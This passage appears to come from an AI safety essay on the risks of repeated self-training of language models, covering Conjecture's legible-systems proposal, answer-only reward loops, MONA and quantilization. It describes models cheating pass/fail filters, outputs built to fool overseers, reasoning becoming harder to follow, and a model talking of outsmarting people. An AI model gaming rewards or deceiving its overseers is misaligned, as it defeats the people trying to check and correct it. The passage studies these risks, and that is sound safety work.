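Self-training might keep some of the argument's benefits if people could follow each step of the model's reasoning. Conjecture hopes to achieve this by building systems from components that people understand and keeping track of any part they don't. For this to work, the steps people read must be the ones that produce the answer. The evidence from loops that reward only the answer is discouraging, since Sullivan and Koller found that two of their three small models became harder for other models to follow. In its original proposal, Conjecture gave few technical details and warned that human thinking is not necessarily robust to something like 100,000 years of recursive self-improvement, so the proposal offers little support for an unlimited number of rounds. Conjecture's later description of the proposal still includes bootstrapping to harder and more complex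 tasks.

Rewarding only correct answers in mathematics or programming could still teach a model to be dangerous elsewhere if it can cheat the filter or if what it learns carries over to other domains. The insecure-code results show that narrow training can have broad effects, but those models learned from bad code, so they are weak evidence about training on correct answers. Zhao and colleagues' Llama model, which occasionally talked of outsmarting people, is a closer case, although its training on short programs may not have been the cause. It is more encouraging that planted traits mostly stayed level or faded over repeated imitation.

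Having people judge every round is more direct, and Meta did something like it when it collected new human comparisons for each round of Llama 3. It works only if the judges can tell good outputs from those that merely look good, which gets harder as the model becomes more capable than they are. *MONA* (2025) partly addresses this for tasks with many steps. Each action receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later, and training ignores what actually happens later. A model then gains nothing from a long-range strategy whose purpose the overseer can't see, though it can still gain from a single action that fools the overseer, which *MONA* describes as an easier problem to deal with.

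Limiting the number of rounds helps if each round can make a dangerous act only slightly more likely. An ordinary pass/fail filter doesn't ensure this, as the tampering example shows. Quantilization limits the increase in each round, but three rounds at 10% can still make an act 1,000 times as likely. To keep the probability of such an act below one in a million, developers would have to show that π0 does it less than once in a billion attempts. They could be 95% confident of that after about three billion samples without a case, but only for the kinds of prompt they had sampled.
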